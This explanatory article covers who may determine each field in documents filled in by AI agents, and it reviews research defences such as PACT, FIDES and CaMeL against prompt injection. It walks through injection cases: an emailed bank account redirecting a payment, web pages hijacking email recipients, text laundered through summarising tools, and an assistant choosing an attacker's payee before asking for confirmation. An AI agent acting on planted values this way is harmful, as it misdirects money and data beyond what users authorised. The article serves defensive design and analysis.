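# Deciding which actor may determine each individual value in AI-generated documents

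## What does it mean to have authority over a single value?

Authority over a value is the right to determine what one field of a document contains. Accounting departments have long had rules about who may write what on a payment form. Software built on large language models now fills in such forms, and it takes the entries from requests, company records, emails and web pages, some of them written by strangers.

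An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, reading material and using other software. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a request for software to perform an action, with a value for each argument the action needs. Ordinary software around the model, known as the host, reads the request and carries it out. Developers give the model a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and the type of value each one accepts. They often force the model's output to fit the schema, which produces structured output. A payment schema might require a number for the amount and a string of a certain length for the bank account, but it doesn't specify who may choose the account. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* that a call can therefore be well formed even when an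 attacker supplied its values.

Attackers usually insert their values through prompt injection, in which they try to steer the model by planting text in material it will read. The planted text often reaches the model together with the user's request.

### A payment record

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay the November invoice from a supplier, Harlow Paper. The agent finds the invoice and an email, apparently from Harlow Paper, saying that the company has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent uses these to prepare a payment record with six fields.

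| Field | Who may determine it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The employee who asks for the payment | The choice of whom to pay belongs to the company, and anyone can print a name on an invoice |
| Bank account | The company's supplier register, at the entry for that supplier | It decides where the money goes |
| Amount | The invoice, up to the limit in the purchase order | The supplier states what it is owed, and the order caps the damage from a false claim |
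| Due date | A calculation from the invoice date and the payment terms in the register | The two companies agreed the terms in advance |
| Approval state | A named approver, acting in the approval system | It releases the payment, and the word "approved" in an email is only text |
| Explanatory note | The model, using any material | People read it and no software acts on it |

The bank account has the tightest rule because criminals target it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put 2025 losses from business email compromise at $3 billion. In this fraud, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier. The Utah Division of Risk Management's *How to Avoid Social Engineering Business Email Compromises* describes the usual method, a legitimate-looking invoice from a known vendor, and asks finance staff to confirm bank accounts through accounting controls. So the invoice is allowed to determine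 the amount but not the account, even if both appear on the same page. That rule requires deciding authority for each value rather than deciding whether to trust the whole invoice.

The first five fields are protected fields, which only named actors may determine, because their values direct or authorise an effect. An "actor" here can be a person, a record, a document or a calculation. The note is a content field, open to material from any source. Deciding which fields to protect is partly a matter of judgment. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, reserve the strictest treatment for arguments that can change the principal, recipient, resource or execution authority of a call, and they class the date of a calendar event as content. Santos-Grueiro protects any argument that can change the external effect. A due date changes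 when the money leaves, so it is protected under Santos-Grueiro's test but probably not under the narrower one.

A content field is harmless only as long as no agent or person acts on it. If another agent later reads the explanatory note and uses it to update the supplier register, the email has indirectly influenced the bank account. When Ameur and colleagues tried 200 attacks on their own defence, the 24 that succeeded all altered content such as email subjects, event descriptions and the text of files.

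### The definition

Let S(f) be the set of sources that may determine field f, and let D(v) be the set of sources that determined its current value v. The value is admissible when D(v) is not empty and every source in it also belongs to S(f) (D(v) ⊆ S(f)). *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses nearly the same method for robots directed by a language model. Each field of a robot's mission has a set of allowed sources. For example, an authenticated operator may set the delivery room, but text the camera reads from a sign may not.

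For the account number in the email, D(v) contains the email but S(f) contains only the register entry, so the value is inadmissible whatever its digits are. The due date is more complicated because it has two sources, the invoice and the register entry, both of which are in S(f). An invoice dated 3 November with thirty-day terms gives a due date of 3 December. If the model moves that date forward because of the email's request for payment by Friday, D(v) also includes the email and the date is no longer admissible.

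Which sources are permitted also depends on the task. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, write this as a relation A_T(r, f), which equals 1 when source r may support fact f under task T and 0 otherwise. If the employee had asked for a list of bank details that suppliers have sent in, so that someone could check them by telephone, the email would be the right source for the number. Similarly, *ToolFence* (2026) counts a value as authorised if the user asked the agent to get it from a named source and it came from that source.

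Even a user's statement is not always enough to set a value. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instructs its checking model to reject what a user says about a field when a record is the authority for that field, and to use the record's value instead. Similarly, an employee who types Harlow Paper's account number from memory has not met the rule in the table. A single ranking of sources from most to least trusted could not reproduce that table, because the register may set the bank account but not the approval state, while the approver may set the approval state but not the bank account.

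Most of the difficulty is in defining "determined". The model handles every value on its way into the record, so if handling a value counted as determining it, no value would ever pass. *ToolFence* labels each argument "user" if its value occurs word for word in the request, "tool" if it comes straight from a tool's output, and "model" if it originates with the agent. A copied value therefore keeps its original source. But a register holds many accounts, and an agent that picks the one belonging to Harlow Packaging makes the decisive choice itself, even though it copies faithfully from a trusted record.

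One repair is to define the source more narrowly, as the table does, so that S(f) contains the entry for the supplier in question, not the whole register. Santos-Grueiro goes further and tracks what influenced the choice of a value as well as where its characters came from. Every source that influenced a protected field must have permission to do so, and at least one must authorise the specific value. The employee's request may then influence which account the host looks up, but only the register entry authorises the number.

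### Proposing, determining, approving and changing

Proposing a value means offering it as a candidate, determining it means fixing what the field will contain, and approving it means letting that content take effect. Someone may also change the value later. The right to do one of these things does not include the right to do the others. Proposing needs the least protection, because the email can suggest a new account and the model can pass the suggestion on without harm as long as the host treats it as a suggestion. Chepuri and Srivastava build their system on this asymmetry. The model may propose any action, but only an authenticated person can expand what the robot is allowed to do.

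Accounting software already separates these acts without any AI. In Microsoft's *Vendor bank account workflow*, an administrator selects which fields of a supplier's bank record need approval. When a clerk edits one of those fields, the new value is a proposal and the old value stays in force. The approver sees both values together and can approve or reject the change. A rejected record goes back for editing. The approver can therefore veto a new account number, which is less power than choosing it.

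In SAP's business software, by contrast, a change to a "sensitive" field enters the supplier's record at once, but the software blocks that supplier from the payment run until a second authorised person has confirmed the change. The person who made the change is never allowed to confirm it.

Agents can make the order of these steps unclear. *GreyZone* (2026) describes a test of a banking assistant that reads a supplier and an amount from an invoice. The testers used a note in the invoice to try to redirect the payment to an account holder they called Alice. In one run, the assistant selected Alice as the payee and then asked the user to confirm. The user could still refuse, but an outsider's text had already determined the payee, and a busy person who recognises the invoice may well approve.

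An approval covers particular values, so later changes need their own rule. If the amount goes from £1,840 to £18,400 after the approver has signed, the record still shows an approval, but nobody approved that payment. Ameur and colleagues guard against this with a hash, a short fingerprint of the checked call. Their software recomputes the hash just before execution and refuses the call if the two differ. Microsoft's workflow covers edits made on screen, while the administrator chooses among three settings for bulk imports. One of these lets an import overwrite every field without approval, including fields that need approval when edited on screen.

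Keeping these acts separate also matters for the record of how a value was decided. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes a trace that links the source evidence, the agent's proposals, and human edits to the final value. Without one, a later reader cannot tell whether a reviewer accepted the agent's suggestion or replaced it. A correction may also stay in an email that the agent never sees, and the agent then repeats the mistake.

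### Correctness, confidence, provenance and permission

Suppose Harlow Paper really has changed banks and the email is genuine. An agent that copies the new number into the payment record has entered the right account, but it has still made an error, because the email was not an authorized source for that field. Conversely, the clerk who keeps the register is authorized to set the number but can still get it wrong by swapping two digits. Santos-Grueiro also concedes that a software agent's diagnosis or code change can be wrong even when every protected field has valid authority.

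Authority over a value is more than a stand-in for correctness. A company trusts its register for a bank account partly because the register is usually right, but average accuracy is a poor guide when an opponent chooses the cases, since a fraudster will send the email that looks most like a true one. For the approval state, there is no outside fact to match until the approver acts, so a model cannot get it right by judging well what the approver would have wanted.

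Confidence is also different from authority. A model may be almost certain that it has read the digits in the email correctly, and it may be right, but that doesn't give the email authority over the value. Many workflows send only uncertain cases to a person, so they would let this one through without review. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 systems that build documents, software and other deliverables, recommends basing review authority on ownership and consequence rather than uncertainty alone.

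Provenance, the record of where a value came from and what influenced it, is closer to authority, and people confuse the two more often. A provenance record is evidence about D(v), but it does not contain S(f), which somebody has to decide. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory, which is a trusted source, but the user never authorised that recipient. The Harlow Packaging account in the payment record is the same mistake. The researchers built 50 such test cases, and a check on provenance alone let all of them through. Their own system, which also compares each value with what the user asked for, stopped all 50 and completed the 50 legitimate tasks tested alongside them. They gave the system a statement of the user's wishes for each task, so the result does not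 show whether it could work out those wishes itself, which is harder.

Permission to use a tool determines whether the agent may prepare a payment. An agent with that permission can still put the emailed account number into the record, even though authority over that number belongs to the keeper of the register, who cannot pay anyone. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested attacks that keep the intended action and change only a value inside it. Across 144 test cases with no defence, the attacker's value ended up in the executed call 93% of the time with Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, and 58% with the older GPT-4o. Checking whether each value's source had authority for that use cut the rates to 9% and 6%. With no attacker present, the check also reduced the share of tasks the Qwen agent completed from 90% to 83%.

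### Authority of whole agents and roles

Most existing schemes attach authority to an agent, a person or a job. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a careful example, lists outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and finds the smallest groups of participants who can bring each one about. In its banking scenario, a case handler who can pay a client directly holds that authority alone. If the handler can only request the payment and a reviewer must approve it, the payment requires both of them. In its analysis of 599 outcomes for the coding agent Codex, switching from approval mode to full access hardly changed what the system could do, but raised the share of outcomes the model could bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

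PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI with access to email, procurement, accounting and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. But counting the participants in a payment doesn't show who chose the account number. The Harlow Paper payment takes two participants whether the number came from the register or from the email. A yes-or-no rule for the whole payment tool can't distinguish these two cases either, and *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit in general form.

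However, the per-value definition treats each field separately, so it cannot express SAP's rule that nobody may confirm their own change. If one employee belonged to the permitted sets for both the supplier and the approval state, that person could request and release the same payment, and every value in the record would still pass. Preventing that requires an additional rule about combinations of acts, a kind of rule that role-based schemes already supply.

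## Why is permission to use a tool not enough?

An employee who lets an agent send email has permitted every email it might write, to any address. The harm usually comes from one value inside the call. When Ameur and colleagues ran their 200 attacks against a plain list of permitted tools, the list stopped none of them, because the attacks changed an argument and not the tool. A check that the tool matched the action the user had requested also stopped none.

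A company could add a rule about sources, such as blocking any email that a web page has influenced, but this would also block many useful requests that mix sources. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a website and email the summary to the boss. The website must be allowed to determine the email's text but not its recipient. Their system, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts, May 2026), therefore sets a separate rule for each argument of a call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, describes a similar system called Agent-Sentry, which also tracks the sources of values entering sensitive arguments. Fan and colleagues go further by proving that whole-call rules fail and measuring the drawbacks of the finer rules.

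### How PACT checks a call

PACT runs in the host and inspects each tool call just before the host executes it. Each tool has a contract that assigns every argument one of six roles. The role sets how much trust a value needs before it may fill that argument.

| Role | Typical arguments | Lowest trust accepted by default |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, account | USER |
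| Command | Executable command, query that changes data | TRUSTED or USER, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access token | TRUSTED |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | EXTERNAL |
| Selector | Identifier, filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Overwrite flag, mode setting | A cautious default |

The four trust levels, from highest to lowest, are TRUSTED, USER, TOOL_OUTPUT and EXTERNAL. Constants from the agent's own framework are TRUSTED, and whatever the user writes is USER. Structured results from internal tools are TOOL_OUTPUT. Web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services are EXTERNAL, since an attacker may have written them.

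Each value v carries a provenance tag with three parts, π(v) = ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩. O(v) is the set of sources that contributed to the value. τ(v) is its trust level, which works as an integrity label, a tag that states how trusted those sources are. B(v) lists obligations, meaning checks that the value still has to pass. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

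When two values are combined, the result keeps every source and obligation from both and takes the lower trust level. A sentence written from the user's request and a web page is therefore EXTERNAL, however little the page contributed.

Before the call runs, the value vᵢ of each argument has to meet three conditions:

- τ(vᵢ) ≥ τᵢ(min), so the value is trusted enough for the argument's role.
- O(vᵢ) ∩ Fᵢ = ∅, so none of its sources is on the argument's list Fᵢ of forbidden sources.
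- B(vᵢ) ∪ Rᵢ ⊆ Discharged, so no obligation remains open, whether it came with the value or belongs to the argument (Rᵢ).

If one argument fails, PACT blocks the call. The checks only compare levels and sets, and 99% of them took less than 272 microseconds.

Contracts come in four levels of precision, because a company may not know what every argument of every tool does. L0 treats the call as a single unit and blocks it if any argument is below TRUSTED. L1 applies one threshold to all the arguments of a capability, while L2 uses the roles in the table. L3 adds typed releases, which let an approved procedure certify a failing value for a named role. Fan and colleagues prove that moving to a finer level can only shrink the set of blocked calls and never lets a forbidden source fill a protected field. In a test with correct tags, every level stopped all the attacks, while the share of legitimate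 tasks completed rose from 8.3% at L0 to 58.3% at L1 and 100% at L2 and L3. A company can therefore start with crude contracts and refine them when people report that legitimate work is being blocked.

The defaults work less well for the Harlow Paper payment. An account number is a target, so it needs USER trust. The number in the email is EXTERNAL, so PACT would correctly block it. But the supplier register is an internal tool, so PACT would treat the correct number as TOOL_OUTPUT and block that too. It would accept a number that the employee typed from memory, which the company's rule forbids. The company could mark the register as TRUSTED, but the register would then meet the trust threshold for every field, including the approval state, and PACT would accept it for any field where nobody had listed it as a forbidden source. Unlike the permitted set S(f), Fᵢ lists only forbidden sources,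 so PACT would accept a source that nobody had considered if its trust level was high enough.

### Two email calls

The separation theorem concerns a tool with two arguments, send_email(recipient, body), and two calls to it.

| Call | Recipient comes from | Body comes from | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The user | A web page | Allow |
| Hijacked | The web page | The web page | Block |

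Fan and colleagues define a flat monitor as one that labels each tool High or Low and makes a single decision about the whole call. If email is Low, the monitor never blocks it, so the hijacked call goes through. If email is High, the monitor blocks any call with an argument below a set trust threshold. But the least trusted argument in both calls is EXTERNAL, because both bodies come from the web page. A threshold above EXTERNAL therefore blocks both calls, including the one the user wanted, and a threshold at EXTERNAL blocks neither. PACT requires USER trust for the recipient but accepts EXTERNAL for the body, so it allows the requested call and blocks the hijacked one.

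The proof holds for any model, however capable, because it is about the information the monitor uses. It doesn't show that tracking sources is the only solution. A developer could give the agent a tool that can write only to the boss, so an attacker couldn't change the recipient, but an office would need a great many such tools. Or the company could permit email only to certain domains, which is already a rule about one argument, though it ignores where that argument's value came from. Ameur and colleagues tried a list of this kind, modelled on a system called Progent. It stopped 19 of 20 attacks adapted from a public benchmark and let every legitimate task through. But it also let through 39 of their 50 cases in which the wrong value came from the company's own material, because a colleague's address is on a permitted domain whether or not the user meant that colleague.

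PACT's defaults would not settle those cases either. An address from the company directory counts as TOOL_OUTPUT, so PACT would block both the manager's address and the legal team's. If someone raised the directory's trust level, both would pass.

### The 17 diagnostic scenarios

To test the rule on its own, Fan and colleagues wrote 17 scenarios covering email, messaging, files, code execution, calendars and calls to other software, and supplied the correct provenance tags. They compared PACT with an undefended agent and with their own reimplementations of FIDES and CaMeL, two defences from 2025 that restrict what untrusted data can do. They measured utility as the share of legitimate calls that went through and security as the share of attacks that failed.

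| Defence | Utility | Security | Legitimate calls blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 8 |
| FIDES (reimplemented) | 66.7% | 37.5% | 3 | 5 |
| CaMeL (reimplemented) | 33.3% | 100% | 6 | 0 |
| PACT at L2 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Fan and colleagues describe each scenario as containing both a legitimate action and an attack, but the error counts are consistent with nine legitimate calls and eight attacks. With so few cases, one error moves a score by more than ten points. The scenarios also all depend on the distinction that PACT draws, and PACT had perfect tags, so its full marks mainly confirm that the software follows its own rule. After finalizing the contracts, the researchers generated 30 more attacks, and PACT handled all of them correctly. This is better evidence because nobody could have fitted the contracts to those attacks.

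In a controlled test, removing roles from PACT reduced utility from 100% to 40% and left security at 100%, because PACT then applied the same standard to an email's body as to its recipient. Removing its memory of earlier steps left utility at 100% but reduced security to 80%. Those failures involved a kind of laundering, in which an agent fetches text from a web page, passes it through a tool that summarises or reformats it, and puts the output into a configuration file. The summary can count as TOOL_OUTPUT, because a tool's output takes the trust level listed in the tool's contract. A monitor that checks only the latest step therefore treats the summary as an ordinary result from an internal tool. But the web page is still in the summary's source set, and PACT checks that whole set against the forbidden sources.

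### Results on AgentDojo

Fan and colleagues then ran PACT on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office applications. They ran all 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks with five models. This time, software inferred the contracts and the tags. In the table, "completed" means the share of user tasks finished, and "resisted" means the share of injections that failed.

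| Model | Completed, no defence | Completed, CaMeL | Completed, PACT | Resisted, no defence | Resisted, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 92.6% | 100% or 96.3% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 88.9% | 100% or 96.3% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% |

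PACT has two security figures on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus because the researchers report 100% for both models in their results table but 96.3% in their text. They also report 96.3% in a separate test of roles whose other figures match those for Qwen-turbo, so the text may be right, at least for that model. All the security figures are multiples of 1/27, so 96.3% means that 26 injections failed and one succeeded.

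The more serious weakness is that the undefended agents resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 injections, which left PACT at most three to stop. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, counts 629 security test cases, because testers can pair each injection with many user tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, advises testers to adapt their attacks to the defence and measure success over repeated attempts, which is a much stronger test than scoring each of 27 fixed injections once.

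On Qwen-max, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini, PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL with the same level of security. It still completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent on all five models, including 15 points fewer on Qwen-plus.

The AgentDojo evidence for roles is also limited. When Fan and colleagues required USER trust for every argument, the agent completed 14.4% of tasks and resisted every injection. When they accepted EXTERNAL for every argument, which amounts to no check, it completed 18.6% of tasks and resisted 92.6% of injections. PACT with roles completed 18.6% and resisted 96.3%. Using roles therefore let the agent complete four more tasks than the strict rule did and resist one more injection than the lax rule did. The controlled test provides stronger evidence for roles, but it relied on perfect tags.

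### Newer models

All five models are old; GPT-4o-mini, for example, dates from July 2024. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran AgentDojo with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B. Without a defence, the most effective group of attacks succeeded 48% of the time against the Qwen model and almost always against the other two. Those are worst-case figures, but they are far enough above the 4% to 11% that Fan and colleagues recorded to suggest that the PACT trials used mild attacks.

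The PACE defence compares each effect of a tool call, and the arguments that determine it, with what the user's request authorised. It also traces paths from untrusted sources to unsafe effects. With GPT-5.6 Luna, PACE cut the worst attack success rate from 100% to 8%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 74% to 72%.

Li and colleagues also tested these two mechanisms separately on a smaller set of cases, using the Qwen model. On the AgentDojo cases, each reduced attack success from 37% to zero. But path tracing, which mostly worked by blocking whole calls, cut task completion from 77% to 14%, while the check on effects left it at 65%. This result on a 2026 model matches the pattern the separation theorem predicts. However, it doesn't isolate the difference between whole-call and per-argument rules, because the check on effects bundles several mechanisms. Li and colleagues credit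 PACT with checking the provenance of arguments, but neither they nor Ameur and colleagues ran it.

### Where the roles and tags come from

PACT's guarantees assume that every role and tag is correct. In the AgentDojo trials, software drafted 74 contracts from the names, types and descriptions in each tool's schema. To tag a value, it searched for an exact match in the user's messages or earlier tool outputs, then for a recognisable transformation of a known source. A language model classified the remaining values, and the software assigned low trust when the classification was uncertain. On 20 real tools, this process got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of provenance tags right.

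The effect of labelling errors depends on their direction. When Fan and colleagues scrambled 10% of roles at random, utility fell to 95.5% and security to 94.5%. Scrambling 20% reduced both to around 91%. But when they labelled every target as content, security dropped to 40%, because the system then accepted any recipient or file path. Labelling all content as targets kept security at 100% but cut utility to 40%. Ameur and colleagues' system has a similar problem. On 150 arguments from six outside connectors, it missed 26% of the arguments that needed strict treatment, so those arguments skipped the strict check.

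The dangerous tagging error is giving a tool's output too much trust. If a search tool's contract labels its results TOOL_OUTPUT, a stranger's web page is trusted as much as a company record, and the merge rule carries that mistake into everything the agent builds from that page. Having a person write the contracts can prevent some of these errors. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, setup took 75 minutes, and PACT then stopped all 13 attacks it met without blocking any of 267 legitimate calls. The trial was small, but it suggests that the work is manageable for a modest set of tools.

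### Are the rivals really whole-call rules?

Fan and colleagues say that PACT looks inside a call while FIDES and CaMeL judge it as a whole, but this is only partly true of FIDES. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FIDES, attaches a separate label to each argument. It uses nearly the same example as Fan and colleagues: a policy for a tool that sends messages can require a trusted recipient while allowing the message to depend on an untrusted web search. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, writes the policy as one limit for the call (π_f) and one for each argument (πᵢ), which a flat monitor could not express. If ℓ is the label on the decision to make the call and ℓᵢ the label on argument i, the call may proceed when ℓ ⊑ π_f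 and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i, where ⊑ means "no more restricted than".

Costa and colleagues tested a coarser policy on AgentDojo. For most consequential actions, it checked only whether the decision to act was trusted, not the labels on the arguments. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages, and the agent fills in a channel name that carries an untrusted label. That was harmless, but the same policy governed the tool for sending money. It would have allowed a payment to use an account number from an email, provided the agent had decided to pay before reading the email. A policy like this may explain why the reimplemented FIDES missed five of the eight diagnostic attacks.

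The scores for these rivals also vary with who ran the tests. Costa and colleagues found no real successes among the AgentDojo attacks once they switched their policies on. In the PACT trials, FIDES resisted between 85% and 96% of injections and did worse than no defence on Qwen-plus, which suggests that the two teams were testing different things. Fan and colleagues report perfect security for CaMeL on all five models, while Li and colleagues found that attacks got past it up to 36% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna. Ameur and colleagues class CaMeL as working value by value, which contradicts its description as a whole-call rule.

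This weakens the claim that PACT's lead of 8 to 16 points comes from checking arguments separately, since the baselines may differ from PACT in other ways. It doesn't affect the theorem, which doesn't depend on how the baselines were built.

### The wrong tool and the harmful message

PACT checks the values in a call but not the reason for making it. Suppose a user has told an agent which folder holds the drafts of a report, and the agent then reads a web page containing planted instructions to delete them. PACT allows the deletion because the folder's path came from the user and so passes as a target. Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee. The rule of Kolluri and colleagues covers them through the limit π_f, which blocks the call if untrusted material influenced the decision to make it. Rules for individual arguments therefore need to be combined with a rule for the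 whole call.

That extra rule keeps an agent from finishing some tasks on its own, because the agent often has to read something before it knows what to do. With the model o3-mini, FIDES completed 50% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person to approve anything. When Kolluri and colleagues told the agent the policies so that it could plan around them, the figure rose to 59%.

PACT also doesn't restrict what a permitted content field contains. In the email example, the web page is allowed to determine the summary, so it can insert a link to a fake login page, which the boss then receives from a trusted colleague. Fan and colleagues found that PACT blocked 90% of property-loss cases on Agent-SafetyBench, a broader collection of unsafe requests, but only 48% of misinformation cases, where the harm is usually in the text itself.

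Content fields can leak secrets too. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that a call can match the user's intent and still send sensitive data to someone who should not have it. Trust levels don't prevent this, because a customer list from the company's own database is more trusted than a web page and is easily allowed into the body of an email. PACT could block it only if someone had listed that database as a forbidden source for the body.

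## Who assigns each field to an actor?

Before software can check whether a source may fill a field, somebody has to decide which sources are allowed to fill it. Clinical trials offer the clearest precedent. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, gathers data on each participant from doctors, patients, laboratories and machines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on those data when it judges a new drug, so it wants to know who or what supplied each value.

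### Data originators in clinical trials

Trial staff keep an electronic case report form for each participant. In *Electronic Source Data in Clinical Investigations* (2013), the FDA calls each entry on the form a data element and ties it to an authorised data originator, meaning a person, system or device that may enter, change or transmit it. A participant can be the originator of a pain score, and a laboratory's reporting system can be the originator of a white blood cell count. The sponsor keeps a list of authorised originators and makes it available at every trial site. The FDA doesn't ask for a table that matches originators to particular fields, so whoever designs the form decides how to match them.

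The software attaches a data element identifier to each value as it enters the form. The identifier records who or what originated the value, when it was entered, and which participant it is about. Nobody should be able to alter the identifier. The form doesn't have to display it, but an FDA inspector should be able to view it.

Copying a value can change who counts as its originator. If a radiologist reads a scan and types "normal" into the form, the radiologist is the originator. If the radiologist sends a report and a doctor running the trial copies the word into the form, the doctor is the originator and the report is the source. For a copied value, the FDA wants to know who entered it and which document an inspector can check it against. An agent that fills in a form is usually copying values, as the doctor does. If it copied a bank account number from the supplier register, the agent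 would be the originator and the register the source. The permitted set S(f) limits which sources the value may come from, and ordinary access rights limit who may copy it.

The rules for changing a value are stricter than those for entering one. The FDA recommends that only the investigator, who leads the trial at a site, or staff acting for the investigator correct data already on the form, although under another passage in its guidance, the originator may also enter a revised value during the investigator's review. Each correction needs a reason and must leave the earlier entry visible. The investigator then signs the completed form for each participant, and must review and sign it again if anyone changes it afterwards. The sponsor, which lists the originators, can view the data throughout but is not among those who may correct them. This separation is useful because the sponsor has the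 most to gain from a good result.

Even the investigator does not review everything. In a blinded trial, the investigator should not know which participants received the drug, and some measurements would reveal this, such as urine concentration in a trial of a diuretic, the FDA's example. The FDA exempts such data from the investigator's review and recommends keeping a list of the exemptions, so that nobody assumes the investigator's signature covers values the investigator could not see.

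The FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) applies the scheme to phone apps and wearable sensors. An activity tracker that transmits data without human help is the originator of those data. If a parent enters answers for a child, the parent is the originator, and the record should include the reason the child is not. When data come from a hospital's health record, the sponsor can name that record as the originator, because the FDA doesn't expect sponsors to trace every person and device that contributed to it.

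The 2024 answers also cover the log of changes, which must include the old value, the new value, who made the change and when. If an automatic check prompts someone to correct an entry, the log should include the original answer and note that software prompted the correction. The same practice would suit an agent that suggests corrections to a clerk.

Most of this is recommended, not required, and sponsors may use other methods that satisfy the regulations. According to the FDA (2024), the 2024 answers replaced 2007 guidance on computer systems but left in place the 2013 document, which the FDA still listed as final in July 2026. In September 2025, the FDA (2025) published *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*, an international guideline on running trials. *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*, a summary, describes similar rules for recording first entries and later changes.

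### Field ownership in ordinary software

Kubernetes runs programs across many computers, and several people and programs may edit the same settings. A person might choose how many copies of a website to run, and an automatic scaler might later change that number as traffic rises. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes how Kubernetes records a manager for each field. Each writer gives a name and submits only the fields it needs to control. If the request would change a field that another writer manages, the server rejects it and reports a conflict. LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) explains that without such a record, one tool can silently overwrite another's work.

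In Kubernetes, nobody has to assign fields in advance. Whoever last set a value becomes its manager. A writer can force a change and take over the field, and an ordinary update never fails because another writer manages the field. Writers also choose their own names. Field management therefore prevents accidents among cooperating programs, but it would not by itself stop an agent that had followed an instruction in an email and forced its change through.

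JSON Schema, a common language for writing schemas, has a `readOnly` keyword, which indicates that an "owning authority" manages a field's value. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) lists checking documents and describing what they mean among the language's purposes, and `readOnly` serves the second. The keyword has no effect on validation, according to Mintlify's documentation, so a document can still pass after an agent has changed the field. A program that receives the changed value may report an error or ignore the change (Liquid Technologies, *Read Only*). Because `readOnly` can only be true or false, it can't name the owning authority or distinguish the supplier register from the approver.

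A database administrator can assign fields by allowing an account to update only certain columns of a table. An agent's account might be able to write a payment's explanatory note but not its approval state. The database rejects any other change from that account, whatever instructions the model has followed. However, the restriction controls which account writes a value, not where the value comes from, so a host that may write the bank account column can fill it from the email as easily as from the register.

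Many web services don't check individual fields, which exposes them to a flaw called mass assignment. A program receives named values from a user and, as *API 03:2023* puts it, "blindly" turns them into an object and stores it. In an example from Akamai's *What Is BOPLA?*, an attacker sets a property called `is_admin` to true and gains extra privileges. Palo Alto Networks lists discount rates and approval requirements as other values that attackers might add. An agent could cause the same harm without an attacker. If the host saves every field the model returns, including the approval state, the model can approve a payment by filling in "approved".

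Developers and database administrators usually make these assignments because they know the software. They can see that a field holds an account number, but they may not know which register the company trusts or who may approve a payment. In a clinical trial, the list of originators belongs to the sponsor because the sponsor is responsible for the data. By the same reasoning, the finance department should assign the fields of a payment record, and the developers should turn those decisions into rules the host can enforce.

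### Four tests for a field

Whoever makes the assignments can settle most fields by asking four questions:

- Does legal or professional responsibility for the value attach to a particular person?
- Does the value already exist in a record?
- Can software compute it?
- Is it somebody's preference?

The examples from trials and Kubernetes fit these questions fairly well. The investigator is responsible for the signature on a case report form. A blood count already exists in the laboratory's system. The scaler computes how many copies of a website to run. A pain score resembles a preference because only the participant can supply it.

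The responsibility test should come first, because a value can pass one of the other tests and still need a person to decide it. For example, software could compute an approval state by comparing the amount with a limit. A company may choose to approve small payments this way, but then someone has to be responsible for the limit.

| Field | What decides it | Assigned to | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
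| Supplier | Preference | The employee who asks for the payment | The employee may choose only from suppliers in the register |
| Bank account | Existing record | The register entry for that supplier | Anyone who can edit the register controls the account |
| Amount | Existing record | The invoice, up to the limit in the purchase order | The supplier wrote the invoice and gains from a higher figure |
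| Due date | Computation | A formula using the invoice date and payment terms | Anyone who can change the inputs or the formula can move the date |
| Approval state | Responsibility | A named approver | The approver has to see the values before accepting them |
| Explanatory note | None of the four | The model | The note needs protection if software starts to act on it |

Assigning a field to a record passes the decision to whoever can edit that record. The FDA lets sponsors stop at a hospital's health record, which they don't control. But a company controls its own supplier register, so it should also assign each field in the register to an actor. Otherwise, a fraudster who persuades a clerk to update the register can redirect a payment without changing the payment record.

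Some records, such as the invoice, also come from people who would gain from a false entry. False entries can affect computed values too. A supplier can bring the due date forward by backdating its invoice, so a cautious company might calculate the due date from the day it received the invoice.

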